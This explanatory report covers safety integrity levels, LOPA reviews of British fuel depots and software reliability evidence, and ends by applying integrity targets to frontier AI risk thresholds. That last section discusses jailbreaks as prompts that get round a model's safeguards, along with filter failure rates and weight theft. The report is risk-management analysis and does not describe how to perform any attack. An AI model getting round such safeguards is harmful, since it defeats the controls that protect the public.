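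| Ship delivers too much | 6.0 | 0.017 |
| Inlet valve fails | 0.7 | 0.15 |
| All five together | 21.9 | 0.0046 |

An analyst who looked at each cause separately and designed for the worst one would specify a PFD of 0.017, which is SIL 1, but all the causes together require 0.0046, which is SIL 2. With the SIL 1 function, explosions would be nearly four times as frequent as the company tolerates. Chambers has seen this mistake in many studies, in part because the original textbook's worksheet has room for only one cause.

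### LOPA studies after Buncefield

After the Buncefield accident, a group of British regulators and companies suggested that fuel depots use LOPA to choose the SIL of their overfill protection. Depots sent their studies to HSE, which passed 15 of them to its laboratory. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009, HSE research report RR716) tabulates the figures from all 15 and reviews seven in detail, chosen to represent different kinds of site and delivery. Most of the studies dealt with petrol, and a few with other flammable liquids such as kerosene and ethanol.

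The most common fault was taking values from the tables in IEC 61511 without showing that they suited the site. For example, nine of the 15 studies gave manual shutdown a PFD of exactly 0.19, although operators at nine depots are unlikely to be equally reliable. A PFD of 0.19 is the result if the equipment and the operator each fail one time in ten.

Where the analysts did not copy a common value, their estimates differed enormously. The total frequency of the initiating events ranged from about once in 4,000 years to nearly 12 times a year. Conditional modifiers reduced the risk by a factor of about 15 in one study and about 2,500 in another. Real differences in the liquids, the sites and what each analyst counted as an initiating event must explain some of the variation, but they can hardly account for a 50,000-fold range in initiating event frequency.

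Many studies also failed to show that their protection layers were independent. Often the same level sensor or controller seemed to serve more than one layer. Some analysts counted one fact several times. For example, they cited the small number of staff on site as a reason nobody was likely to be in the danger area, and again as a reason an explosion was unlikely to kill anyone.

A company that Chambers and colleagues call Company G counted staff training as a conditional modifier of 0.2 and its fire alarm and emergency procedures as another of 0.5. The reviewers suggested removing both, which would raise the calculated risk tenfold, equivalent to one SIL. But they thought some of the company's other figures were too cautious, and they considered its proposed SIL 2 system reasonable. Company F sent only an annotated spreadsheet and recommended no new safeguards. The reviewers found possible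 errors, and correcting them could have led to a requirement of SIL 1 or higher. The company later decided to install a SIL 2 system.

None of the 15 studies explained how the analysts had looked for causes, so the reviewers could not tell whether any were missing. Only one tested how much its conclusion depended on its assumptions, and it varied just one of them. Several did not state clearly which harm their tolerable frequency covered, who was at risk, or which hazards were included.

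Eleven of the studies still recommended a new or replacement safety system with a SIL, which the reviewers thought was a good position given the problems they had found. The reviewers worked from the companies' documents and did not check them against the sites. Their findings show that the numbers were poorly supported, but not whether the depots' true risks were higher or lower than the studies estimated.

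The 2009 guidance for fuel depots included detailed advice on LOPA, and HSE then asked for new studies from the 50 British sites with tanks of this kind. Chambers and Pearson report that some of the new studies had better supporting evidence, but many of the same faults recurred. Some studies still counted an alarm on the gauge as a safeguard in scenarios caused by that gauge failing. In one study, a second operator checked the first operator's reading of the tank level. The analyst gave each operator a one in 1,000 chance of error and multiplied the two to get one in a million. But colleagues at the same site tend to make related mistakes, so the second check may add little. HSE's specialists considered even one in 1,000 very low for an operator. One engineer did not know where his company's error probabilities came from, only that the company had always used them.

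Ignition probabilities had a similar problem. Depots often cited a 1990 report whose data came from blowouts on offshore platforms. Those data are a poor guide to how likely a wide, shallow cloud of petrol vapour is to ignite as it spreads across a tank farm and perhaps beyond its fence.

### What the originators complain about

Bridges and Dowell, who wrote the textbook, have similar complaints about the wider chemical industry. They work for a consultancy that carries out LOPAs and teaches the method, so they have a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need expert help. They rely mainly on experience with clients and seldom give counts. But some of their advice goes against their commercial interest, since they want companies to do far fewer LOPAs. They had expected analysts to use the method for 1 to 5% of the scenarios from a hazard study, but some clients insist on it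 for all of them, which leaves less time to look for unnoticed hazards.

Bridges and colleagues mainly complain that analysts choose a PFD from a list and nobody then does the maintenance needed to achieve it. They illustrate this with relief valves, which open to let gas out when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. Plants often fit isolation valves on either side so that technicians can remove the relief valve for testing, and if someone leaves one closed, the relief valve can't protect the vessel. In studies by several companies, the relief valve itself had a PFD of 0.001 to 0.02. The chance that someone had left an isolation valve closed was 0.01 to 0.04, even though the valve was tagged as one that should be open.

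AIChE's later guidelines on protection layers therefore set the PFD of such a relief valve at 0.1, ten times the usual table value. A site can claim a lower PFD if an independent audit shows that staff leave the valves closed less than 0.5% of the time, or if it installs something more reliable than tags, such as switches that prevent the plant from starting until the valves are open. Claims about how reliably operators respond need evidence too. Most companies the consultancy deals with have a programme for testing equipment, but most have none for testing whether operators respond correctly to critical alarms.

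The other major complaint concerns enabling conditions and conditional modifiers. Bridges and colleagues say that when the calculated risk is too high, some analysts "cook" the numbers by adding factors until the risk meets the target. Some companies classify consequences by the size of the release, and their categories already account for the probability of ignition and of people being present. An analyst who multiplies by those probabilities again counts them twice.

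A factor chosen in good faith can still understate the risk. Suppose a chemical reaction takes eight hours, and a loss of cooling can make it run out of control only during two of them. An analyst might multiply the yearly frequency of cooling failures by the fraction of the year that these critical periods occupy. But the cooling may have failed unnoticed earlier, and then the reaction runs away as soon as the critical period begins. The factor is valid only if someone confirms beforehand that the cooling works, which some plants do by running a dummy batch.

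Bridges and colleagues conclude that analysts should avoid both kinds of factor. AIChE's *Guidelines for Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in Layers of Protection Analysis* instead sets out protocols for using them, and Chambers includes both in his worked example, subject to conditions. Leaving them out overstates the risk wherever the factors are genuine. Bridges and colleagues themselves believe that the industry tends to overestimate risk and buy safety systems it does not need. For example, some teams assume that a vessel will burst once the pressure exceeds the relief valve's setting, although manufacturers test vessels at 130 or 150% of that pressure and a rupture is unlikely below about 300%.

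### How accurate LOPA needs to be

Bridges and colleagues estimate that any single number in a LOPA could be ten times too high or too low. In the tank example, a tenfold error in the figure of 0.002 fatal accidents a year would change the required PFD to 0.05 or 0.0005, so the trip could need anything from SIL 1 to SIL 3. The final result could be even further off, because the same managers and maintenance staff look after all the safeguards, and where they do poor work, several factors will be too optimistic at once.

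They consider any calculated risk below one in 10,000 a year unsupportable, since nobody has enough experience of such rare events to check it. By that standard, even the tank's tolerable frequency of one in 100,000 a year is too low to verify. The worked example in the 2003 edition of IEC's guidance ends with a risk of death by fire of 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ a year, or about once in 180 million years.

Bridges and colleagues cite nuclear power as a warning. Analysts calculated that a reactor core would melt down about once in a million years of operation, but the authors count five published meltdowns in roughly 9,000 reactor-years, more than 500 times the predicted rate. The comparison is crude because it pools reactors of very different designs and includes Chernobyl, but a discrepancy that large is hard to attribute to the choice of reactors alone.

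The defence of LOPA is that companies can use it to compare options and find gaps without knowing the true frequency of an accident. AIChE claims only that it gives an order-of-magnitude estimate "with fairly reproducible results". Bridges and Dowell advise companies to trust the comparison between alternatives rather than the numbers. In the tank example, moving the alarm to its own sensor reduces the risk from a stuck gauge about tenfold, whether the gauge sticks once in ten years or once in thirty. The analyst can also see from the worksheet, without any failure data, that the alarm and the level loop share a sensor.

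Consistency can also help when analysts compare a scenario with the tolerable frequency. According to Bridges and colleagues, most companies set their targets by applying LOPA or a similar method to plants that experts already considered well protected. If the standard PFDs are all somewhat too optimistic, the target is too strict by a similar amount, and the errors partly cancel. This works only if analysts keep to the same rules and values, which those assessing the British depots did not. It also fails when the target comes from outside the method, such as a regulator's limit on a worker's yearly risk of death, because nothing offsets an optimistic PFD.

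## What a safety integrity claim rests on: failure rates, testing and development rigour

A fuel depot can use LOPA to work out how reliable its trip must be. Somebody then has to show that a particular level switch, controller and valve are that reliable, and a calculated PFD is only part of the evidence. ABB's *SIL methodology*, an equipment maker's guide to checking such claims against IEC 61508, lists two further conditions. The equipment must meet architectural limits, which concern how many parts can fail before the function stops working. It must also have enough *systematic capability*, which depends on how carefully people designed and built it. The SIL claimed for the function can be no higher than the lowest that the three conditions allow.

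ABB illustrates this with a trip that opens a valve when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The architecture and the systematic capability would each allow SIL 2, although two of the devices have no systematic capability data. But the calculated PFD is 0.091, which is only just within SIL 1, so the trip is SIL 1. A better pressure sensor and valve would lower the PFD, but the trip could not exceed SIL 2 unless the designers also raised the other two limits.

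The architectural limits depend mainly on two quantities. *Hardware fault tolerance* is the number of faults a group of devices can have and still do its job. A single shut-off valve has a fault tolerance of zero, while two valves in the same pipe, either of which can stop the flow, have a fault tolerance of one. The *safe failure fraction* is the share of a device's failures that either trigger the trip unnecessarily or are detected by the device's self-checks. The limits are stricter for devices whose failure modes engineers do not fully understand or for which they lack dependable field data, and these include most programmable electronics. ABB's example includes one such device, a barrier that limits the electrical energy in a circuit. About 97% of its failures are safe or detected, but it has no backup, so it cannot support more than SIL 2. This limit applies however low the barrier's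 calculated PFD is, which gives some protection against an underestimated failure rate.

### Calculating the PFD

The PFD comes mostly from *dangerous undetected failures*, which disable the trip and stay hidden until a proof test or an overflow reveals them. Other failures contribute less. If the level switch closes the valve when the tank is half empty, the depot loses part of a delivery but no petrol escapes. If the controller detects its own fault and raises an alarm, someone can repair it within hours.

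Let λ be the number of dangerous undetected failures per hour and T the number of hours between proof tests. Suppose that each test finds every fault, and that technicians repair what they find. If failures occur at a constant rate, the probability that the trip is broken t hours after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt as long as it is small. The probability therefore climbs in a nearly straight line from zero just after one test to λT just before the next. A demand could come at any point along the line, so the PFD is the line's average height:

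PFD ≈ λT ÷ 2

With one dangerous undetected failure per million hours and a test every year, the PFD is 0.000001 × 8,760 ÷ 2, or about 0.0044. The table shows the PFD if the depot tests the same trip less often.

| Time between tests | Average PFD | Probability of being broken just before a test | SIL band of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.0044 | 0.0088 | SIL 2 |
| 2 years | 0.0088 | 0.018 | SIL 2 |
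| 3 years | 0.013 | 0.026 | SIL 1 |

If the depot postpones the trip's tests, the trip can drop from SIL 2 to SIL 1 even though the equipment hasn't changed. A supplier's PFD therefore means little without the test interval it is based on. ABB describes a controller certified with a PFD of 0.0000225, based on a test every eight years. Testing it every six months would reduce the PFD to one sixteenth of that figure.

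Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues (2009) also point out in *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems*, a handbook widely used in the Norwegian oil industry, that a function's probability of failure can meet its target on average but exceed it shortly before each test. With a two-year test interval, the trip in the table has a more than 1% chance of being broken at any given moment in the last ten months.

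Real proof tests also miss some faults. Hauge and colleagues describe how technicians may test a gas detector by feeding gas in through a special port, a test that does not reveal whether dirt has blocked the main opening. A valve may close in a routine test but lack the force to close against full pressure in an emergency. Suppose the yearly test of the trip finds 90% of dangerous faults, and the other 10% remain until the depot replaces the equipment after ten years. The PFD is then 0.9 × 0.0044 + 0.1 × 0.044, or about 0.0083, nearly twice the PFD with a perfect test.

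The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) shows the same effect in a realistic design, a pressure trip with three sensors and two valves. With perfect yearly tests and an allowance for failures with a shared cause, the risk reduction factor is 717. With more realistic tests, it is 295. One reason is that the valve test does not check for internal leaks, which account for 15% of failures in the data for that kind of valve. Both results are within SIL 2, but only the first would be enough for a plant whose LOPA called for a factor of 500.

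### Where failure rates come from

The 61508 Association took its rates for sensors and valves from a data handbook by SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute that also published Hauge and colleagues' method. It based its estimate of what the valve test misses on OREDA, a database of equipment failures from the oil industry. Such collections are possible because hardware fails through physical processes like corrosion and wear. *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) explains that engineers can therefore use past failures of similar components to estimate a new component's failure rate before it enters service. For instance, a thousand switches that each work for ten years accumulate about 88 million hours. At one dangerous failure per million hours, about 88 would fail, enough for a fairly precise estimate.

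The estimate is useful to the depot only if the depot's switch resembles those in the records. Hauge and colleagues warn that databases often combine equipment of different sizes and designs, used in different conditions. A constant failure rate may also be too simple an assumption for some equipment. ABB strongly discourages companies from using their own past experience as evidence of systematic capability, for reasons that also apply to failure rates. Many plants throw away a faulty device and fit a spare, so nobody learns why it failed. Past experience also counts only for devices used in the same way and in a similar environment.

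Manufacturers' predicted failure rates are often at least ten times lower than the rates plants have recorded in operation, according to Hauge and colleagues. If the true rate for the trip in the table were ten times higher, its PFD with yearly tests would be 0.044, and it would be SIL 1 instead of SIL 2.

Hauge and colleagues think one important reason is that manufacturers leave out failures they attribute to how a plant installs, uses or maintains the device. They find this understandable, since a manufacturer can't control what its customers do. But if a technician isolates a sensor for maintenance and forgets to reconnect it, the tank has no more protection than if the sensor had worn out.

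IEC 61508 leaves most such failures out of the calculation too. Engineers calculate the PFD from random hardware failures and use qualitative measures to prevent systematic ones. Hauge and colleagues acknowledge that this is because rates of systematic failure are hard to predict and differ between applications, but their own method includes them in the PFD. They argue that systematic failures can be the largest contributor to the total, and that rates from field data already include some of them. Leaving out the rest would make the predicted risk reduction greater than the plant will achieve.

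### Why software gets rules instead of a rate

In the 61508 Association's first calculation, the computer and its input and output modules contribute about 0.15% of the total PFD, while the valves contribute about 80%. The computer appears almost perfect because the calculation covers only its hardware. The calculated PFD would be the same if a programmer had entered the wrong pressure limit or overlooked a rare combination of inputs.

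Software faults are systematic, so every copy of a program has them, and replacing one copy with another does not remove them. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, argues that methods based on random failures therefore cannot give a failure rate for software, and that testing software for long enough to gain high confidence would not be feasible.

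Part 3 of IEC 61508 deals with the problem through tables of development methods, which it recommends more or less strongly depending on the SIL. The methods include testing each module separately, static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it, and formal proof, which shows mathematically that a program meets its specification. Even SIL 1 requires sound basic engineering, which according to Redmill includes a repeatable and documented process, thorough checking and independent assessment. Higher levels require more rigour. The IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition of Part 3 still has a mandatory annex on choosing methods.

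The result is a level of systematic capability. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin (2020) explains that the standard omits the probability of systematic failure by design and uses this non-numerical rating instead. A component with systematic capability 3 is suitable for a SIL 3 function, but one with systematic capability 2 is not. Developers can claim a higher rating if they use more of the listed methods.

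The aviation industry separates software from failure rates more explicitly. DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA, assigns software a level according to how badly its failure could affect the aircraft. Level A is for software that could contribute to a catastrophe. Higher levels require developers to meet more objectives and to have more of their work checked independently. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote a warning in DO-178C that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". An engineer calculating how often a flight control system will fail may therefore include a failure rate for its circuit boards, but may not derive one for its software from the software's Level A status.

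IEC 61508 is therefore a weaker precedent for numerical targets than the SIL table suggests. Engineers can estimate the PFD of a valve because thousands of similar valves have failed before. They had no comparable data for software, usually the most complex part of the system, so the standard requires them to follow certain methods instead. IEC 61508 doesn't prove that engineers know how to verify a maximum failure probability for an AI model's filters, which are more complex still.

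### Do the methods deliver the numbers?

Bishop (2005) recounts in *SILs and Software* that HSE introduced integrity levels in its guidelines for programmable systems, in place of a number, because people thought systematic failures could not be treated as probabilities. IEC 61508 later attached a band of failure rates to each level but kept the recommended software methods. A reader could therefore easily, but wrongly, infer that software developed with the SIL 3 methods will fail at a SIL 3 rate.

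Bishop says there is no technical basis for that inference. Redmill similarly describes the choice of methods for each level as a set of value judgements about what would support a reasonable claim. He cites a warning by Hamilton and Rees against concluding that a system is SIL 3 because SIL 3 was required and the developers followed the SIL 3 process. Following the process produces evidence and increases confidence, but somebody still has to assess whether the evidence is good enough, and it usually cannot prove that the software meets the numerical target. Johnson, in lecture slides on safety integrity levels, calls the reasoning circular. Engineers follow a recommended process because they can't measure the software's failure rate, but without that rate they can't easily measure whether the process succeeded.

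Short (2019) notes in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* that the European standard for railway software prescribes the same measures for SIL 3 as for SIL 4, and the same for SIL 1 as for SIL 2. Yet the permitted failure rates of neighbouring levels differ by a factor of ten, which identical measures can hardly account for.

Redmill reports two reasons for keeping the numbers in the standards. Better testing and measurement might one day make the numbers verifiable, and meanwhile the numbers give different industries a common reference point. The second reason has some force, because a company combining a valve, a computer and a program in one function needs some way to say that all three are good enough. But a standard can do this without numbers. The British motor industry's 1994 software guidelines, which Redmill also reviews, use phrases such as "extremely improbable", because the people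 who wrote them recognised that nobody could measure such low failure rates with confidence.

Ladkin defends the general idea but criticises how the standard applies it. He would trust a program more if its developers had written it in a language designed for proof and compiled it with well-checked tools than if he had sent the specification to an unknown company and accepted whatever came back. He complains that the standard covers whether developers used a method, but not how, why or for what (quoted in Morgan, 2020, a reply in the same discussion). Morgan has often seen programmers take a similar attitude, ticking the boxes without considering whether the practices suit the task.

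The third edition of Part 1 may remove some of the confusion. Genorma's catalogue lists a clearer distinction between the required SIL and the achieved systematic capability among the edition's main changes. This would make it harder to present a rating of the development process as a measured failure rate, but the failure rate would still need to be measured.

Some engineers think software does have a failure rate. Short argues that the difference between random and systematic failure depends on the observer. An operator can't predict when a worn component will fail, because nobody has tracked the physical causes, or when a faulty program will fail, because nobody anticipated the input that triggers the fault. On this view, a program has a failure rate in a given use even though its faults don't change, because the inputs that trigger them arrive unpredictably.

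Daniels and Tudor reply that the usual statistical models also assume that the probability of success is the same every time the program runs, which often isn't true. In their example, a program whose only fault is that it mishandles 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016. It would work for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail the next day. They accept that the assumption might hold for a simple interlock that keeps no memory of earlier inputs. A PFD may therefore be meaningful for a program that only compares a tank's level with a limit, but may not be for a large program that stores data and depends on its surroundings.

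### The evidence from real projects

Bishop tried to connect the methods to a failure rate through the number of faults left in a program. Suppose a program has N dangerous faults when realistic testing begins, and developers fix each one the first time it causes a failure. After H hours of testing, according to a theory Bishop developed with Bloomfield, the rate of dangerous failures is at most:

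N ÷ (2.718 × H)

Guaranteeing the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour after 10,000 hours of testing requires N, the average number of dangerous faults per program, to be no more than 0.27. This means at least 73% of programs developed this way must have none. For SIL 4, at least 99.97% must have none. Each higher SIL allows only a tenth as many dangerous faults, which Bishop thinks partly justifies the extra rigour, though he says it is hard to know how many faults the extra methods remove.

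He then applied the formula to a real program of 200,000 lines, whose developers had followed a process that complied with SIL 1. They had found 800 faults, of which 25 were dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults were left when final testing began. After 1,060 hours of testing, the worst-case rate under the formula was one dangerous failure every 1,440 to 2,880 hours. SIL 1 allows no more than one in 100,000 hours. Bishop believes the true rate could be up to ten times better, but that would still be far short of SIL 1. The equipment later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which is too short to show that it met the target. It was still safe enough for its purpose, because other safeguards limited the harm its failures could do.

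These data come from a single project, although Bishop says they are fairly typical of SIL 1 developments. More generally, the number of faults tends to grow in proportion to a program's length, so the same methods would leave about a twentieth as many faults in a program of 10,000 lines. Bishop calculates that this shorter program would meet the SIL 1 target. The same methods can therefore lead to very different failure rates, which a table matching methods to a SIL does not reflect.

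A more direct test would compare software developed to different levels, as analysts did with the code of the C-130J, an American military transport aircraft. Praxis Critical Systems' *SPARK*, a brochure for a programming language the company sold, reports that the analysts found no statistically significant difference in remaining errors between Level A and the less strict Level B. But Daniels, who led one of the teams of analysts, says in *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019) that most of the code had not yet been through the checks the aviation standard requires. The analysts also counted everything from potentially catastrophic defects to spelling mistakes in documents. If he is right, the comparison provides little evidence about whether the levels work, because much of the work that distinguishes them had not yet been done.

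The data suggest that some methods matter. Praxis reports that code in its own language had a tenth as many remaining errors as code in Ada, a general-purpose language often used in aviation. Ada code had a tenth as many as code in C. Daniels, who has no stake in the product, agrees on the order, but points out that only one program was written in the Praxis language. But errors per line don't determine the failure rate, since one error may cause a failure every day and another may never cause one.

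Habli and colleagues cite a 2001 assessment by McDermid, which found that the evidence did not support the assumption that stricter levels produce software with lower failure rates, though McDermid did not regard this as conclusive. According to *Software Safety Arguments*, better data are scarce because investigators have difficulty detecting software failures in accidents, companies treat failure data as commercially sensitive, and the required failure rates are extremely low. Habli and colleagues propose that developers should instead argue from evidence about the finished software and explain why it gives enough confidence for the particular safety function.

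Short looked for an answer in railway signalling, where thousands of SIL 4 systems have been in service for decades. He estimated from manufacturers' publications and industry statistics that the systems he could count had run for a total of 710 million hours. He knew of no accident caused by an unsafe failure in any of them, but to be cautious he assumed there had been one, which gives about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per hour.

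However, a SIL limits unsafe failures, and most of these do not cause an accident. For example, a signal may wrongly show green when no other train is nearby. Companies rarely publish such failures, so Short estimated their number from British records of trains passing red signals, in which about one in 500 dangerous cases led to an accident. Assuming 100 to 1,000 unsafe failures per accident, he inferred a rate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures an hour, which is 10 to 100 times the SIL 4 limit of 10⁻⁸.

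Short's estimate is high partly because he assumed an accident that never happened, and because he found no figures for much of the equipment in use. When he added plausible guesses for some of the missing equipment, the rate fell to about 10⁻⁸, the edge of the SIL 4 band. He does not conclude that the equipment fails to meet SIL 4, and the published data are consistent both with equipment that meets that target and with equipment that misses it by a wide margin.

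Daniels and Tudor find the record of airliners more reassuring. After nearly 30 years of DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, they know of no passenger flight on which an aircraft was lost because software developed to these standards failed to implement its requirements correctly. About 27,000 commercial jets were in service by 2021. They take this as evidence that a demanding process can be sufficient without a numerical failure rate. The record is strong evidence that the industry's practices as a whole work well, but it does not show how much the software standard contributed compared with pilots, backup systems and other precautions.

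Their claim also excludes accidents in which the software did what its requirements specified but the requirements were wrong. In 1993 an Airbus A320 ran off the runway in Warsaw, partly because its software delayed some of the braking until sensors registered weight on both main wheels. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, the software followed its requirements when it pushed the nose down after a single sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson: "Software-related accidents are usually caused by flawed requirements".

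## Paired risk and control thresholds for frontier AI, read as integrity targets

Campos and colleagues start with a limit on harm, as the engineers at a fuel depot do. They call this limit the *risk tolerance*, the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. They prefer that developers state it as a probability and a severity over a period of time, such as a maximum yearly chance of causing a given economic loss. A developer that can't quantify the severity can describe a scenario and give its probability. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

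Nobody can measure a yearly chance of disaster by testing a model, so the paired risk and control thresholds apply to measurable proxies. The risk threshold applies to a *key risk indicator* (KRI), a proxy for the danger, and the control threshold applies to a *key control indicator* (KCI), a proxy for how well the safeguards work.

### Fixing two quantities to find the third

For any risk tolerance and KRI threshold, there is a minimum KCI threshold that keeps the risk within the tolerance, so fixing any two determines the third. A developer that has chosen a tolerance and measured its model can work out how well the safeguards must perform, much as an engineer works out the PFD a trip needs. It can also start from its existing safeguards and work out how capable a model it may build. Campos and colleagues think the second case is closer to the position AI companies are in, because few safeguards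 exist against the gravest risks and capability is the main thing a developer can still vary. A developer that chooses a model and its safeguards without stating a tolerance still implies one, but outsiders can hardly tell what it is.

Developers should do most of this work before the final training run, so that they don't have to halt development because the safeguards fall short. They can often predict a large model's abilities from those of smaller ones, so they can estimate which KRI thresholds it will probably reach and prepare the safeguards in time. Starting early also lets them make the decisions before they face pressure to meet a release date.

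Campos and colleagues describe three kinds of KCI:

- *Containment* KCIs concern access to the model, above all the theft of its weights. Where no continuous measure exists, developers can use security levels, which grade how hard the model is to steal for different kinds of attacker.
- *Deployment* KCIs concern misuse and accidents. One example is a score on a benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Another is the number of jailbroken interactions per month.
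- *Assurance process* KCIs concern evidence that a model capable of serious harm will not cause it. An example is the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can reverse engineer accurately enough. As of early 2025, no such process had given a high level of assurance for a large language model.

Of these examples, only the benchmark score resembles a PFD, because it divides failures by attempts. A monthly count of jailbroken interactions is closer to the frequency of the hazardous event, and it would fall if fewer people attempted jailbreaks, even if the filters were no better. A security level is an ordered category like a SIL, but a developer has to estimate how likely theft is at each level before using it in a calculation. It is unclear how the share of reverse-engineered components would translate into a chance of harm.

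Campos and colleagues give a fictional example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the chance of causing $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. The example has a KRI threshold, a KCI threshold and a tolerance, but it omits the arithmetic that should connect them, which would require estimating how much a model scoring 60% raises the chance of such damage and how much level 3 lowers it. Security against theft would also not stop a criminal who pays for an account. Campos and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such links are still difficult to establish with current methods, and that proper risk management will require better ones.

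### The engineering terms and their AI counterparts

| Engineering method | Fuel tank | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous event | Petrol overflows | The model gives usable help with a weapon |
| Demand | Filling runs past the limit | Someone makes a serious attempt to get such help |
| Safety function | The trip closes the inlet valve | Refusals and filters withhold the help |
| Safe state | Closed valve, level no longer rising | The attempt ends without usable help |
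| Tolerable frequency | Highest accepted yearly frequency of a fatal overflow | Risk tolerance |
| Required PFD | Largest share of demands on which the trip may fail | KCI threshold for the safeguards |
| Estimate of the unguarded risk | Delivery records, failure rates, study of explosions | Risk model based on the KRI |

The fit is loosest in the last row, because a tank's demand rate is already a frequency, while a KRI measures what a model can do. A developer cannot tell from a 60% score on a hacking benchmark how many criminals will try to use the model or how many would succeed.

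Developers therefore need a risk model to convert the score into a frequency. Campos and colleagues want them to break each scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each, using experts where there are no data. For instance, experts in a Delphi survey, who give estimates over several rounds and see one another's answers, could identify which hacking task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by ten percentage points. Scores on a benchmark built from such tasks could then be linked to real-world risk. But that link would still rest on the experts' opinions, and even for British fuel depots, whose equipment is far better understood, analysts produced initiating event frequencies that differed 50,000-fold.

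Unlike the hazard from petrol, the hazard from a finished AI model can grow, because a developer or user can make the model more capable by giving it tools or better instructions. A model that tested below a KRI threshold may later exceed it. Campos and colleagues therefore want developers to repeat the tests during training and after release, and to watch for changes outside the company, such as criminals making more use of language models.

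The safe state is another weak point. While the developer runs the model on its own computers, it can block a response, close an account or withdraw the model. Once the developer has released the weights, or a thief has copied them, it can do none of these things, and the filters' PFD no longer matters. Containment therefore has to prevent the theft.

### A worked control target

The mapping makes it possible to derive a KCI threshold in the same way as the PFD of a trip. Every figure in this example is hypothetical. Suppose 50 people or groups a year make a serious attempt to carry out a certain kind of attack with a model's help. With no safeguards on the model, each attempt would have a 0.002 chance of ending in an attack that would not otherwise have happened. The tolerance is 0.0005 such attacks a year, or one in 2,000 years. Then:

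attacks per year = attempts per year × chance of success with an unguarded model × PFD

Without safeguards, the model would lead to 50 × 0.002 = 0.1 attacks a year. The required PFD is 0.0005 ÷ 0.1 = 0.005, so the safeguards may fail in no more than one attempt in 200. If a more capable model raises the chance of success to 0.02, that limit falls to one in 2,000.

| | First model | More capable model | More capable model, ten times as many attempts |
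|---|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts per year | 50 | 50 | 500 |
| Chance of success, unguarded | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Attacks per year, unguarded | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Tolerated attacks per year | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Required PFD | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Equivalent band | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

The right-hand column covers the case where a better model attracts more attackers. A rise in capability could then affect the requirement through both the chance of success and the number of attempts.

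The same equation gives the largest capability that existing safeguards can support. If the best available safeguards had a PFD of 0.02, the developer could accept a chance of success of at most 0.0005 ÷ (50 × 0.02) = 0.0005. Even the first model's chance of success is four times that limit, so the developer could not release it.

Fifty demands a year would put a tank's trip in high-demand mode, but multiplying by the PFD is still reasonable here if the safeguards fail by missing certain requests rather than by breaking down. The equation also treats each attempt as a single demand with a fixed chance that the safeguards fail, although an attacker whose first request is blocked can rephrase it and try again.

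The chance of success should include only the increase due to the model. Suppose one attempt in 2,000 would succeed without any AI. Fifty attempts a year would then produce 0.025 attacks a year, 50 times the tolerance, even if the safeguards never failed. AI companies' thresholds also consider what the model adds, but they don't always use the same baseline. One of OpenAI's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A later baseline makes the same model appear to add less risk.

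The sum needs a separate term for theft. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that somebody steals the first model's weights and publishes them, and that all 50 attempts in the following year then use the unguarded copy. The expected number of attacks from one year's chance of theft is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, which is twice the tolerance even if the filters on the developer's own service are perfect. The risk also grows over time because published weights remain available. After ten years at the same yearly chance of theft, the probability that the weights are public is nearly 10%, and the expected number of attacks is almost 0.01 a year. A developer that set a KCI only for its filters would miss most of this risk.

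### What the numbers would need behind them

To estimate the number of attempts, a developer first has to define what counts as a serious attempt. It can then search its logs for them and compare the results with police and intelligence reports. But the count will leave out attempts that its monitoring misses, which are the ones most likely to have got past the safeguards. Past counts are also a poor guide for a model with new capabilities.

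The chance of success is harder to estimate. Researchers can give volunteers a harmless task that resembles part of an attack and measure how much the model helps them. For steps that nobody may safely or legally test, they have to ask experts. Errors multiply across steps, so if an analyst's estimate for each of four steps is too low by a factor of two, the final figure is too low by a factor of 16, which is more than one SIL. A depot can compare its estimates with thousands of past deliveries, but there are no comparable records of AI-assisted attacks.

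The PFD needs tests that resemble real attempts, in sufficient number to support a claim as strong as one failure in 2,000.

Whoever sets the tolerance has to say exactly which harm it covers and whether it applies to one model, one company or the whole industry. If ten developers each allowed themselves 0.0005 attacks a year, the public would face 0.005. Campos and colleagues define the tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems, and describe it as a budget that a developer can divide between capabilities, for example by allowing more cyber risk to build a better coding model. They do not explain how developers should divide the budget among themselves. The LOPA studies that did not add up the risks from each cause of an overflow had the same gap on a smaller scale.

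### How close companies come

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria based on the proposal by Campos and colleagues. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, which includes tolerances and paired thresholds.

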